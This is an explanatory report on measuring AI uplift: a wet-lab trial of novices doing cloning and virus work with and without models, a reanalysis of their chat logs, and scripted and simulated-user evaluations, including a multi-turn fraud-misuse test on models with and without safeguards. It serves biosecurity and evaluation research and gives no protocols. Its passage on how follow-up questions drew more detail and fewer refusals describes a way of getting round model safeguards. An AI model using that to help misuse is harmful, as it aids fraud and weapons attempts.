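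People with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture. An increase in use of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes 1, or no association. Uploading more images did not predict success either, and 40% of the group never uploaded any, although models can use photographs to help with troubleshooting.

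Hong and colleagues write that this argues against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more use leads to better results. The evidence for their claim is weak, because the data do not rule out an odds ratio of 2.73, which would be a large benefit.

Participants chose how much to use the models, so those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The analysis also covered only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The results rule out a very strong link between chatting more and succeeding on that task. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test predicted success better, with 1.9 times the odds for each additional standard deviation, but only 127 participants took the test, at the end of the trial.

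### Was the trial too hard or too easy?

Righetti writes in the METR post that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI on biology in the real world. Some features of the design lead to overestimates and others to underestimates. The answer also depends on whether the trial is used to estimate how much more often people succeed with AI or how many people would succeed at all.

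Participants worked 20 hours a week and could not study the tasks outside their sessions, with or without AI. Without that rule, a determined person could spend every evening asking a model about the day's failure, while someone without a model could spend the evening reading. The ban on outside study would therefore hide some uplift only if models made evening study more productive, as the written tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest. The ban probably made the trial underestimate uplift for people with plenty of time.

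The lack of a human teacher probably had the opposite effect. The organisers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. A real novice might know someone with laboratory experience, take a course or ask strangers for help. Neither group had these options, which are the most obvious substitute for a model, so models could look more useful than they would to someone with a good teacher. The trial may be realistic for a person working in secret who could not safely ask anybody.

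Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, safety staff and nearly everything else they needed. Hong and colleagues say that the trial left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and that the results don't show participants could have done this alone. For cloning, participants could send their DNA for analysis and get the results within 24 hours, which is much clearer feedback than a novice would usually have.

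All of this would tend to make both groups more successful than they would be outside the trial. Its effect on the ratio is harder to predict, because nobody tested whether models are better at helping people set up a laboratory than at helping them work in one.

Separating the tasks also made the work easier. Someone who failed at cloning could still try to produce the virus, because the organisers supplied the DNA for that task. In a real project, each step would use the output of the one before, so a small early mistake could ruin months of work. The organisers had also simplified the cloning, and Active Site says that the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The 5 to 7% of novices who completed all three core tasks is therefore not an estimate of the share who could build a dangerous virus.

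Even so, more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without AI. Experts had expected this task to be difficult for beginners because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. The control groups in the two pilots also did well. The result bears on a wider dispute about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse.

The models ran without safety classifiers, but this probably made little difference, since the tasks were harmless.

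How well people used the models is probably a larger uncertainty. Righetti notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well, and that other companies can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. A novice with two years of daily practice might do much better than one with four hours of training. But Active Site's participants were not typical beginners. Those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, against a norm of 100, and most were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They were probably better than most people at learning from a textbook, which may have helped the control group as much as the LLM group.

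The models also changed during the trial, with four frontier launches by Righetti's count. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The result is therefore an average over several models, and it is hard to say how well GPT-5 would have done over eight weeks, because people had only a short time to learn to use the newest models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst risk from leading models, particularly now that developers have built specialised biology tools. Reflection's own laboratory trials, for models more capable than those in its paper exercise, were still at an early stage when it released Beam.

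## What the conversations in the eight-week trial show

In Active Site's trial, people with language models did no better at molecular cloning than people with only the internet. Perhaps they had good plans but lacked the skill to carry them out, or the models gave them plans that could not work. The difference matters because a better model can fix a bad plan but may do little for poor laboratory skills. Success rates cannot separate these explanations, but the organisers had kept the participants' chat logs, laboratory notebooks and requests for materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes what a team from SecureBio and RAND found in those records.

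### How bad plans passed as good ones

Part of the cloning task needed no laboratory skill. Before joining any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable joining method, which they could do at a desk by examining the sequences closely. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step because everything afterwards depended on it, and because they expected a model with enough context to get it right. The notebooks also made it fairly easy to check what each person had done.

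The team reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's metadata and analysed their conversations with the models. In the trial's original coding, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for cloning, and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 made the correct products. On those numbers, 44 people had a sound plan but could not carry it out, which looks like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

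But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and many then chose the wrong ones to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step using the pieces each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

| The 60 people who requested materials | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | — | 4 |
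| Workable plan, no success | 44 | 17 |
| Success | 12 | 12 |

After the recoding, 33 people had chosen the right pieces, and 29 of them had also chosen a method that would work. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were still using an unworkable plan at the end. The original coding had attributed only four failures to the choice of materials.

The other 17 of the 77 never requested any materials. Some of them had probably left, since 13 people in the LLM group dropped out or missed too many sessions. Others may have found the task too confusing to start.

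The recoding also weakens one of the trial's findings. Hong and colleagues reported that people with and without models requested the correct materials at similar rates, but that measure could count a request as correct even when the person making it had little idea which pieces to use. The counts in the table cover only the LLM group. Recoding the control group the same way could show that the models misled people more often than the internet did, or that people using the internet made just as many mistakes on their own.

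### From a bad plan to bad advice

The conversations show that models often gave incorrect advice, as Hong and colleagues had already noted. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". However, a wrong choice in a notebook does not prove that a model recommended it.

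The participants may have contributed to some of these errors. A model needed the sequences and a clear account of the goal to choose the pieces, and a novice might have left either out. Hong and colleagues found that people had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture, where a general question gets a useful answer, but struggled to get accurate answers about cloning, which required the model to analyse particular sequences. Some people may also not have followed good advice, as was probably the case for some novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

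Wrong advice could therefore explain at most 31 of the failures at this step, the ones with bad plans. Even so, a good part of the failures weren't due to poor manual skill. Whatever the mix of poor answers and poor questions, those 31 people failed before manual skill could make a difference.

The control group worked on the same problem without a model and did only slightly better, so the models were not the main reason novices did poorly. The models may have helped some people and misled others, or made little difference to most.

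### Why 41% is only a possible rate

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, the rate for the bench step was 12 out of 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the true rate "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan. They might have made some other mistake at the bench.

They would probably have done worse than the 29, because people who worked out the right plan or recognised good advice were probably more careful or more capable on average, which would also have helped them at the bench.

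Coding only the last attempt can overcount both planning failures and bench failures. Someone who used the right pieces, spoiled the assembly and then switched to the wrong pieces counts as a planning failure, although a bench failure came first. Someone who found the right plan in the final week counts as a bench failure, although another month of practice might have been enough. The sample is also small, with 12 successes in 29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59% even before allowing for these coding problems.

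If better advice had given all 31 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 13 more people would have finished the cloning. That would have raised the success rate with models from 16% to 32%. The control group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.7. If only half as many of the 31 had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.3. If none of them could do the bench work, it would have stayed at 0.85.

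Better cloning advice would have had less effect on the trial's main outcome, which also required success at cell culture and virus production. Only 14 people with models produced the virus, so better cloning advice could have raised the number finishing all three core tasks from four to at most 14, or 18% of those with models. That would be nearly three times the control group's rate.

### Errors that survived the retries

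Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 (52%) were using an unworkable plan in their last attempt, despite unlimited retries and quick analysis of their DNA. The earlier calculation of persistent errors assumed that bad advice would permanently block half of the people using a model, which is very close to this result.

The count shows only that any retries had not corrected the error by the time people stopped. One mistake did not necessarily last for weeks in each case. Some people may have made a single attempt and given up, while others may have tried several wrong plans in turn.

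A likely reason is that a bad plan and bad technique can produce the same result. A beginner gets no usable product from joining the wrong pieces or from joining the right pieces carelessly. Someone in their third week in a laboratory will naturally blame their technique. If they tell the model only that the experiment failed, it may well suggest ways to improve that technique, and a more careful attempt at the same bad plan will fail again. An experienced biologist would probably check the plan first.

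A failed experiment can reveal a mistake in a model's advice that the user could not have seen in the text, but in this trial failures often did not, even with good laboratory feedback. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, says in Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad, which is too strong as a rule.

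### What newer models get right

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. Their main illustration contrasts a 2025 model that recommends the wrong pieces and the wrong method with a 2026 model that gets both right. Torres also said in May 2026 that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found progress across generations of models too, with recent gains concentrated in the harder tasks.

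The newer models still make many mistakes on larger tasks. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, models must plan a whole cloning procedure, and GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% overall. This is consistent with the SecureBio and RAND result, because choosing from a short list of ready-made pieces is much easier than producing a plan in which every part must be right. Most of the failures did not come from missing basic knowledge. The models could do many of the separate operations but did not reliably combine them into a working design.

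Asking again helped less than it would have if each attempt were independent. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, produced plans that passed 27% of the time, so ten independent attempts per problem would have left only about two of the 50 problems unsolved. Instead, all ten attempts failed on 14 problems. On those problems, a novice who asked the same question again would probably get another bad plan. On the problems the model sometimes solved, the novice would still have to work out which plan was good. Someone with a laboratory could test several, but that takes time and materials.

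These attempts all started from scratch, without the result of a failed experiment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) comes a little closer to the help a person needs after a setback. Its 149 tasks ask a model to change an existing procedure, as scientists had done in real experiments, and to track how the change affects later steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These tasks also have no conversation, and the benchmark's designers suggest adding it in future work.

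### Vague questions

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than the 2026 models do. This difference may matter as much as the improvement in the models' best answers. If a model can answer a poor question nearly as well as a good one, novices need less prompting skill, and the model's standalone score better indicates how much help they could get from it.

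But adding detail to a prompt does not fix every problem with it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on operating specialised software for biological design. They wrote prompts at several levels of detail to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More biological detail sometimes helped, but on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. Lee and colleagues think the extra information did not address the models' errors, which often involved handling data or running the software.

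The same models could usually name a suitable tool for a stated function, and many scored around 80% on such questions. They did worse when the question described a scenario and they had to work out which function it required. A novice in a laboratory usually brings the second kind of question, because they can describe their situation but don't have a clear idea of what to ask.

Experience with chatbots might also affect the quality of a person's questions. In the trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous experience with language models changed how much people benefited (P = 0.12). They could test this only for cell culture, the task on which models already gave good instructions, so the result provides little evidence about cloning.

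### What a replay cannot show

Researchers can update an old trial by giving its recorded messages to a newer model. This is much cheaper than another eight weeks in a laboratory, and it tests the model on what novices actually wrote. But a recorded conversation is a fair test only until the new model first gives a different answer.

Suppose a participant asked on Monday which pieces to use, received a wrong answer, and wrote on Friday that the experiment had failed. If a newer model answered Monday's question correctly, the participant would have used different pieces and seen a different result, so Friday's message would make no sense. They might have succeeded and moved on to the next task, or spoiled the assembly and asked something that nobody in the trial asked.

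The researchers could keep the old model's answers in the conversation and have the newer model answer only the final message. That would be a useful test of whether the newer model notices a mistake already in the plan. But it would not show what would have happened to someone who had used the newer model from the start, because that person would have had different mistakes to correct.

A replay also leaves out the laboratory work. Someone with the right plan in the second week would have had more time to practise it and might have improved with each attempt. Or they might have distrusted the correct answer, asked a second model and followed worse advice. The old records cannot show which would have been more common.

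Testing newer models on the old models' mistakes can show that they avoid those mistakes, but not whether they make others on steps the old models got right. This selection makes the newer models look better than they would on a random sample of questions. The replay could also understate their advantage, because people who never got far enough to ask about the pieces left little to replay, and a better model might have got some of them started.

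Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial that could directly test whether the newer models help. That trial will also have a timing problem, since Hindustan Times counted four new frontier models in the six months it took to publish the first trial.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Some commentators had thought the trial's headline result confirmed that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot pass on. Others had thought the 2025 models were not good enough yet.

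The case for a lasting barrier rests mostly on the difficulty of recovering from failed experiments. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. According to the newspaper, knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one is a skill that can't be learned from a textbook alone. On this view, better written advice helps novices reach the difficult part sooner but does not enable them to complete it.

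In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that the term “tacit knowledge” covers too many things. They distinguish know-how that someone could write down but usually has not, physical skills such as muscle memory, and knowledge that a group shares. They then rank laboratory skills by how long a novice would take to learn them.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
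|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no documentation covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement in the table's lower rows is a real barrier for novices. They object to treating the whole table as one barrier, because they believe the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. They therefore think it unwise to rely on novices' inexperience for security.

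Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 biological and biomedical degrees in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living systems. Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not how many could learn it alone, since most of these students presumably learned from teachers in equipped laboratories.

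The trial is better evidence on that point because its participants had no teacher. Most of the control group passed the warm-up and more than half succeeded at cell culture, which fits the estimates in the top rows. But very few completed all three core tasks, so skills that are fairly easy to learn one at a time may be hard to combine within eight weeks.

The reanalysis supports SecureBio's argument in one respect. Those who blamed the cloning failures on a lack of bench practice were partly wrong, because choosing pieces of DNA from their sequences is not a physical skill, and close reading was enough to find the answer. The two SecureBio pieces are not independent, since Mak is an author of both, but anyone with access to the notebooks could check the count.

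People who see tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier can reply that a trained biologist would have noticed the bad plan. The model's mistake created the obstacle, but people may have failed to get past it because they lacked judgement, which is what this camp means by tacit knowledge. On this account, newer models will help novices with the steps the models get right, but novices will be just as stuck wherever the models go wrong. How much the barrier matters then depends on how many serious errors remain and whether a beginner can tell that the plan is at fault.

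The trial cannot settle that, because eight weeks is too short to measure skills that take years. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information is one small step on a long pathway, and that researchers rely on "snapshots" because the risk is so hard to test from end to end. To measure the bench step properly, the trial's organisers would have had to give a random group of novices the correct cloning plan at the start. That group's success rate would have replaced the uncertain 41% and shown how much was left for a model to fix.

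## Scripted conversations and simulated users as a cheaper substitute

Human trials like Active Site's go out of date quickly, and replaying their chat records can only partly update them. Some researchers therefore test models in conversations without volunteers. They either write the user's questions in advance or use a simulated user, a model that plays the human. Both methods are cheap to repeat on each new model, but they can replace human trials only if they predict what people would achieve.

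### A script for three crimes

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested how much models help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives to trick their staff (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). Using UK fraud law and records of past incidents, they divided these crimes into six stages, including planning, researching a target and avoiding detection. For each stage they wrote an opening question and a follow-up asking for more detail, making a 12-question conversation. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the sequence was realistic. Each crime had versions for three kinds of offender (a lone amateur, a lone offender with technical skills and an organised group) and two wordings, one stating the criminal purpose and one giving an innocent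 reason.

The follow-up question was the same whatever the model had answered, so every model faced identical questions, but the imaginary criminal could never report that something had not worked. Mai and colleagues still found, while developing the test, that two questions per stage drew more detailed answers and fewer refusals than one. They give no figures, but this suggests that asking only one question per stage would have understated how much help the models would give.

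GPT-4.1 graded every answer on two six-point scales. One measured how close the answer came to being ready to use. The other compared it with a web search: a 2 meant the answer was no better than basic search results, a 3 that it organised the information more efficiently than manual research, and a 4 that it gave detailed guidance with troubleshooting. Experts judged what a search would have found, but nobody ran the searches. Mai and colleagues list this lack of a measured baseline as a limitation.

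They tested fourteen models:

- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.1
- OpenAI's o4-mini and o4-mini-deep-research
- Mistral's Small 3.2, Medium and Large
- xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4
- two "uncensored" models, versions of Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B retrained to remove their safeguards

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the institute's web summary by Mai and colleagues gives no results for later ones.

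Of 20,088 answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for readiness to use, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2 when compared with web search. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave relatively little help to users who did not make an extensive effort to get around their safeguards. The readiness scores support this conclusion better than the web search scores do, since nearly a third of the answers were rated as at least more efficient than searching by hand.

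Refusals also lowered the averages, as they did in Long-Form Virology, because each refusal scored 1 and half of the questions stated a criminal purpose. For identity theft, the average score against web search was 1.25 when the question stated that purpose and 2.39 when it did not. The uncensored Llama, a small model from 2024, gave the most usable answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least usable. The ranking therefore mainly measures safeguards and gives little idea of what a strong model could contribute without them.

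The script did capture one effect that a single question would miss. In one run, a model refused a question because the sequence so far "strongly indicates malicious intent", but in another run it answered the same question with technical details. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to help, but also more evidence of the user's intent.

### What people leave out of their questions

Experts wrote and checked the questions in that script, whereas real users write their own. *ChatBench* measured how much this matters, using 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Paid online workers answered some questions alone and others after talking to GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. Each model also answered every question 50 times with no person involved. The dataset has 7,336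 conversations.

Accuracy with a person differed from the model's own accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and by 21 points when the model had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require. On individual questions, the two correlated at only about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Users copied out the question, got an answer and submitted it, as a benchmark assumes, in only 34% of conversations.

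When people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that it always got right alone, it had given them the right answer only 36% of the time, so most of them had no correct answer to reject. Usually the person had asked something different from the question in front of them, often leaving out a necessary fact. The novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues also did worse than the models, but doubting correct answers seems to have hurt them more.

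Conversation sometimes helped, too. The model supplied the right answer in almost half of the cases where a person correctly answered a question that the model nearly always got wrong alone.

The gap was much wider in a medical trial that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main figures:

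| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. Their synergy ratio on identifying conditions was at most 0.36, lower than on the biology tests where novices did worse than the models.

According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants often did not know what information the model needed, and its replies often mixed good and bad recommendations. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, but one reported the "worst headache ever" and the other a "terrible" headache. The model told the first to go to hospital and the second to lie down in a dark room.

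CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes in the trial seemed to come from users. It quotes Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, who points out that people may ask about an invented illness differently from their own. It also includes OpenAI's reply that the version of ChatGPT in the trial has been phased out. The trial covered a single consultation, so it could not show whether people would learn what to mention over several. The team plans another study that will follow people over time.

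### Facts that arrive one at a time

People leave things out partly because they don't have all the facts at the start. The 39% loss that *ImpactBench* cites comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which simulates this situation. The paper splits each of 600 requests from existing benchmarks, for tasks such as coding, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while some keep melting, and the model has to work out how long he will need to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, then supplies one fact per message.

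Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models for about $5,000. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which fact to reveal next and how to word it. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model that guessed too early could still succeed later. Even so, every model lost at least a third of its score, averaged across the tasks. When the researchers listed the same reworded facts in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

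The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less consistently. Their best runs were only 16% worse than before, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They tended to answer before they had all the facts, guess at the rest, and then build on their own wrong answers. Two messages were enough to cause the problem. Restating everything at the end recovered only about half of GPT-4o's loss.

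Unlike the bad cloning plans that people kept following in Active Site's trial, this kind of mistake stays in the conversation and affects the model's later answers, even if the user has done nothing wrong.

Two reruns in 2026 found a smaller loss in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) independently ran the same six kinds of task in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original study, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

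Li and colleagues also replaced all of the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the typical loss. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected half of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. A model's earlier replies therefore explain only part of the loss.

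Giving models outside information doesn't solve the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), models that could look up documents gave better answers overall but still did worse when the question arrived in pieces. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants. They report that their method for correcting this significantly reduces the drop in performance.

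The loss also seems to appear with questions that real people wrote. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening question and 59.0 on the next. This evidence is weaker because the second question is different from the first and may be harder.

Applying a 33% reduction to weeks of use would be a mistake, because the real loss could be smaller or larger. Laban's team advises users to ask for a summary of their requests when a conversation goes wrong, and to start a new one from that summary. Someone who uses a model every day might discover this, while the simulated user never does. But Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the loss in real conversations, because their simulated user never wandered off the subject and always supplied every necessary fact in the end.

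### Simulated users against real ones

*ChatBench* tested whether a simulated user could predict how accurate real people would be. It trained GPT-4o on the real conversations about 237 of the questions, then had it play the user on the other 159. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and real people's accuracy on each question.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
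|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one-letter answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free-form answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user was a worse guide than the model's own free-form answers because it rarely made the mistakes people make. Training helped a lot, but a correlation of 0.63 still accounts for only about 40% of the variation between questions. For Llama, the trained simulator did barely better than testing the model alone, which is much simpler.

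The training also depended on thousands of conversations with real people, so this method extends a human trial to more questions but still requires one. The researchers tested the simulator on questions left out of its training, but did not leave out any models, so the results do not show whether it would work for a newly released model. For laboratory work, Active Site's chat records may be the closest thing to suitable training data, but they come from only 77 people doing a handful of tasks.

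Larger comparisons come from customer service. In the τ-bench benchmark, one model handles requests to an airline or a shop while another plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks. The model serving them, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

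The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They volunteered names and order numbers at the start, while people tended to give partial details. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing the customer. When something went wrong, people complained, whereas simulators politely tried another approach. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, it resembled those people less overall.

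Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers both underestimated and overestimated people's success on 18 of the shopping tasks. People in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had failed all five runs, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of this mismatch probably comes from sorting the tasks by the simulator's own results. If the simulated customer's true success rate on a task were 31%, it would still fail all five runs about one time in six. Changing the model that played the customer also moved the success rate by up to nine points, which could change how two models rank.

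These results suggest that a simulated user does not give a reliable upper limit on how helpful a model can be. Overstating a model's helpfulness might be acceptable in a safety test, but a simulated user may understate it on the hardest tasks, which matter most for serious misuse. The results are also only loosely comparable to misuse, because a customer mostly supplies information while the model does the work, whereas someone attempting serious harm would have to do much of the work themselves.

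Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between models, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the conclusions hold. That approach seems sensible here too. A simulation could show which models and steps are worth testing with people, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof of safety.

### What a simulated month would leave out

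These methods capture the back-and-forth of a conversation, but only on a small scale. The fraud script has 12 questions, while someone who attended every session of Active Site's trial would have sent about 900 prompts at the average rate of 23 a day. Nobody has shown whether the losses that Laban and colleagues measured over a few messages would grow, level off or disappear over hundreds.

Simulated users also capture the problem of partial information, but in a simplified form. Laban and colleagues' simulated user has every fact from the start and reveals them one by one. A novice in a laboratory may lack the crucial fact, or may have seen it without realising that it matters.

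None of these tests includes a physical result, but a program could simulate one for some steps. In Active Site's cloning task, whether the pieces of DNA fit together depends on their sequences, so a program could check a simulated novice's choice and report a failed experiment if the pieces don't fit. The test would then show whether the model questioned the plan or just suggested more careful technique. The program could not reproduce the effects of a contaminated sample or an unsteady hand, and the simulated novice would have to describe the failure as vaguely as a real novice would, which current simulators are bad at.

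A simulated user doesn't learn unless researchers build that in. The one in *ChatBench* imitates people who answered about a dozen questions in a single sitting. It would not get better at asking questions by week three, or lose confidence in the model as Active Site's participants did by week eight.

Motivation is harder to judge. A script continues to its twelfth question even if the model has refused the first eleven, and a simulated user doesn't get tired or bored. In that respect, both may be closer to a determined attacker than a volunteer paid by the hour is. But a determined attacker would also look elsewhere when a model stopped being useful, as some of RAND's teams did when they went back to searching the web, and a test limited to a conversation with one model can't include that.

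## What weeks of AI use do to people in ordinary work and study

Unlike simulated users, real people learn, form habits and come to rely on their tools. Researchers can study these changes more easily in schoolwork, chess or software than in a dangerous project, because there they can give people similar tasks many times.

AI can improve people's work while they have it but leave them less able to do that work without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in an exam without it. A test of people using the model would have measured only the improvement. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did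 better with AI tended to do worse without it, though the correlation was modest (−0.31, among 97 people).

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a loss of skill can appear. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

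In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem. Because wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

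The other two experiments followed the same pattern. The table shows the results for the final three problems in each, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: control group | Solved: AI group | Skipped: control group | Skipped: AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 73% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

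The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. The rule excluded 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, which used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude, the gap in solve rates fell from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

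In the second experiment, the loss was mostly among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

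The drop might also come from switching tasks. By the final problems, the control group had been calculating for ten minutes, while many people in the AI group had been typing requests and reading replies and suddenly had to calculate for themselves. People who had just lost a calculator would probably do worse too. In the second and third experiments, the control group also lost a sidebar, which contained solved examples or reading tips, so the change of screen does not explain the gap, though the change of activity still could. People who asked for hints did better, but this does not rule out an effect of switching, because they had probably kept calculating and had less of a switch to make.

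Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. A test the next day would help to show whether the drop in performance was brief or lasting. The AI news site ActuIA lists the immediate testing among the study's limits, along with its narrow tasks and its use of a single model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effects could build up over months or years of use, but their experiments do not test this.

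### The same students a week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use any AI tool and the rest use none. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, 204 of the students returned for a second test and a second essay, also without AI.

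On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and students with access to it scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used AI, so the gain for actual users was probably larger.

Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the AI group's lead on the first test. Students in that group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the test.

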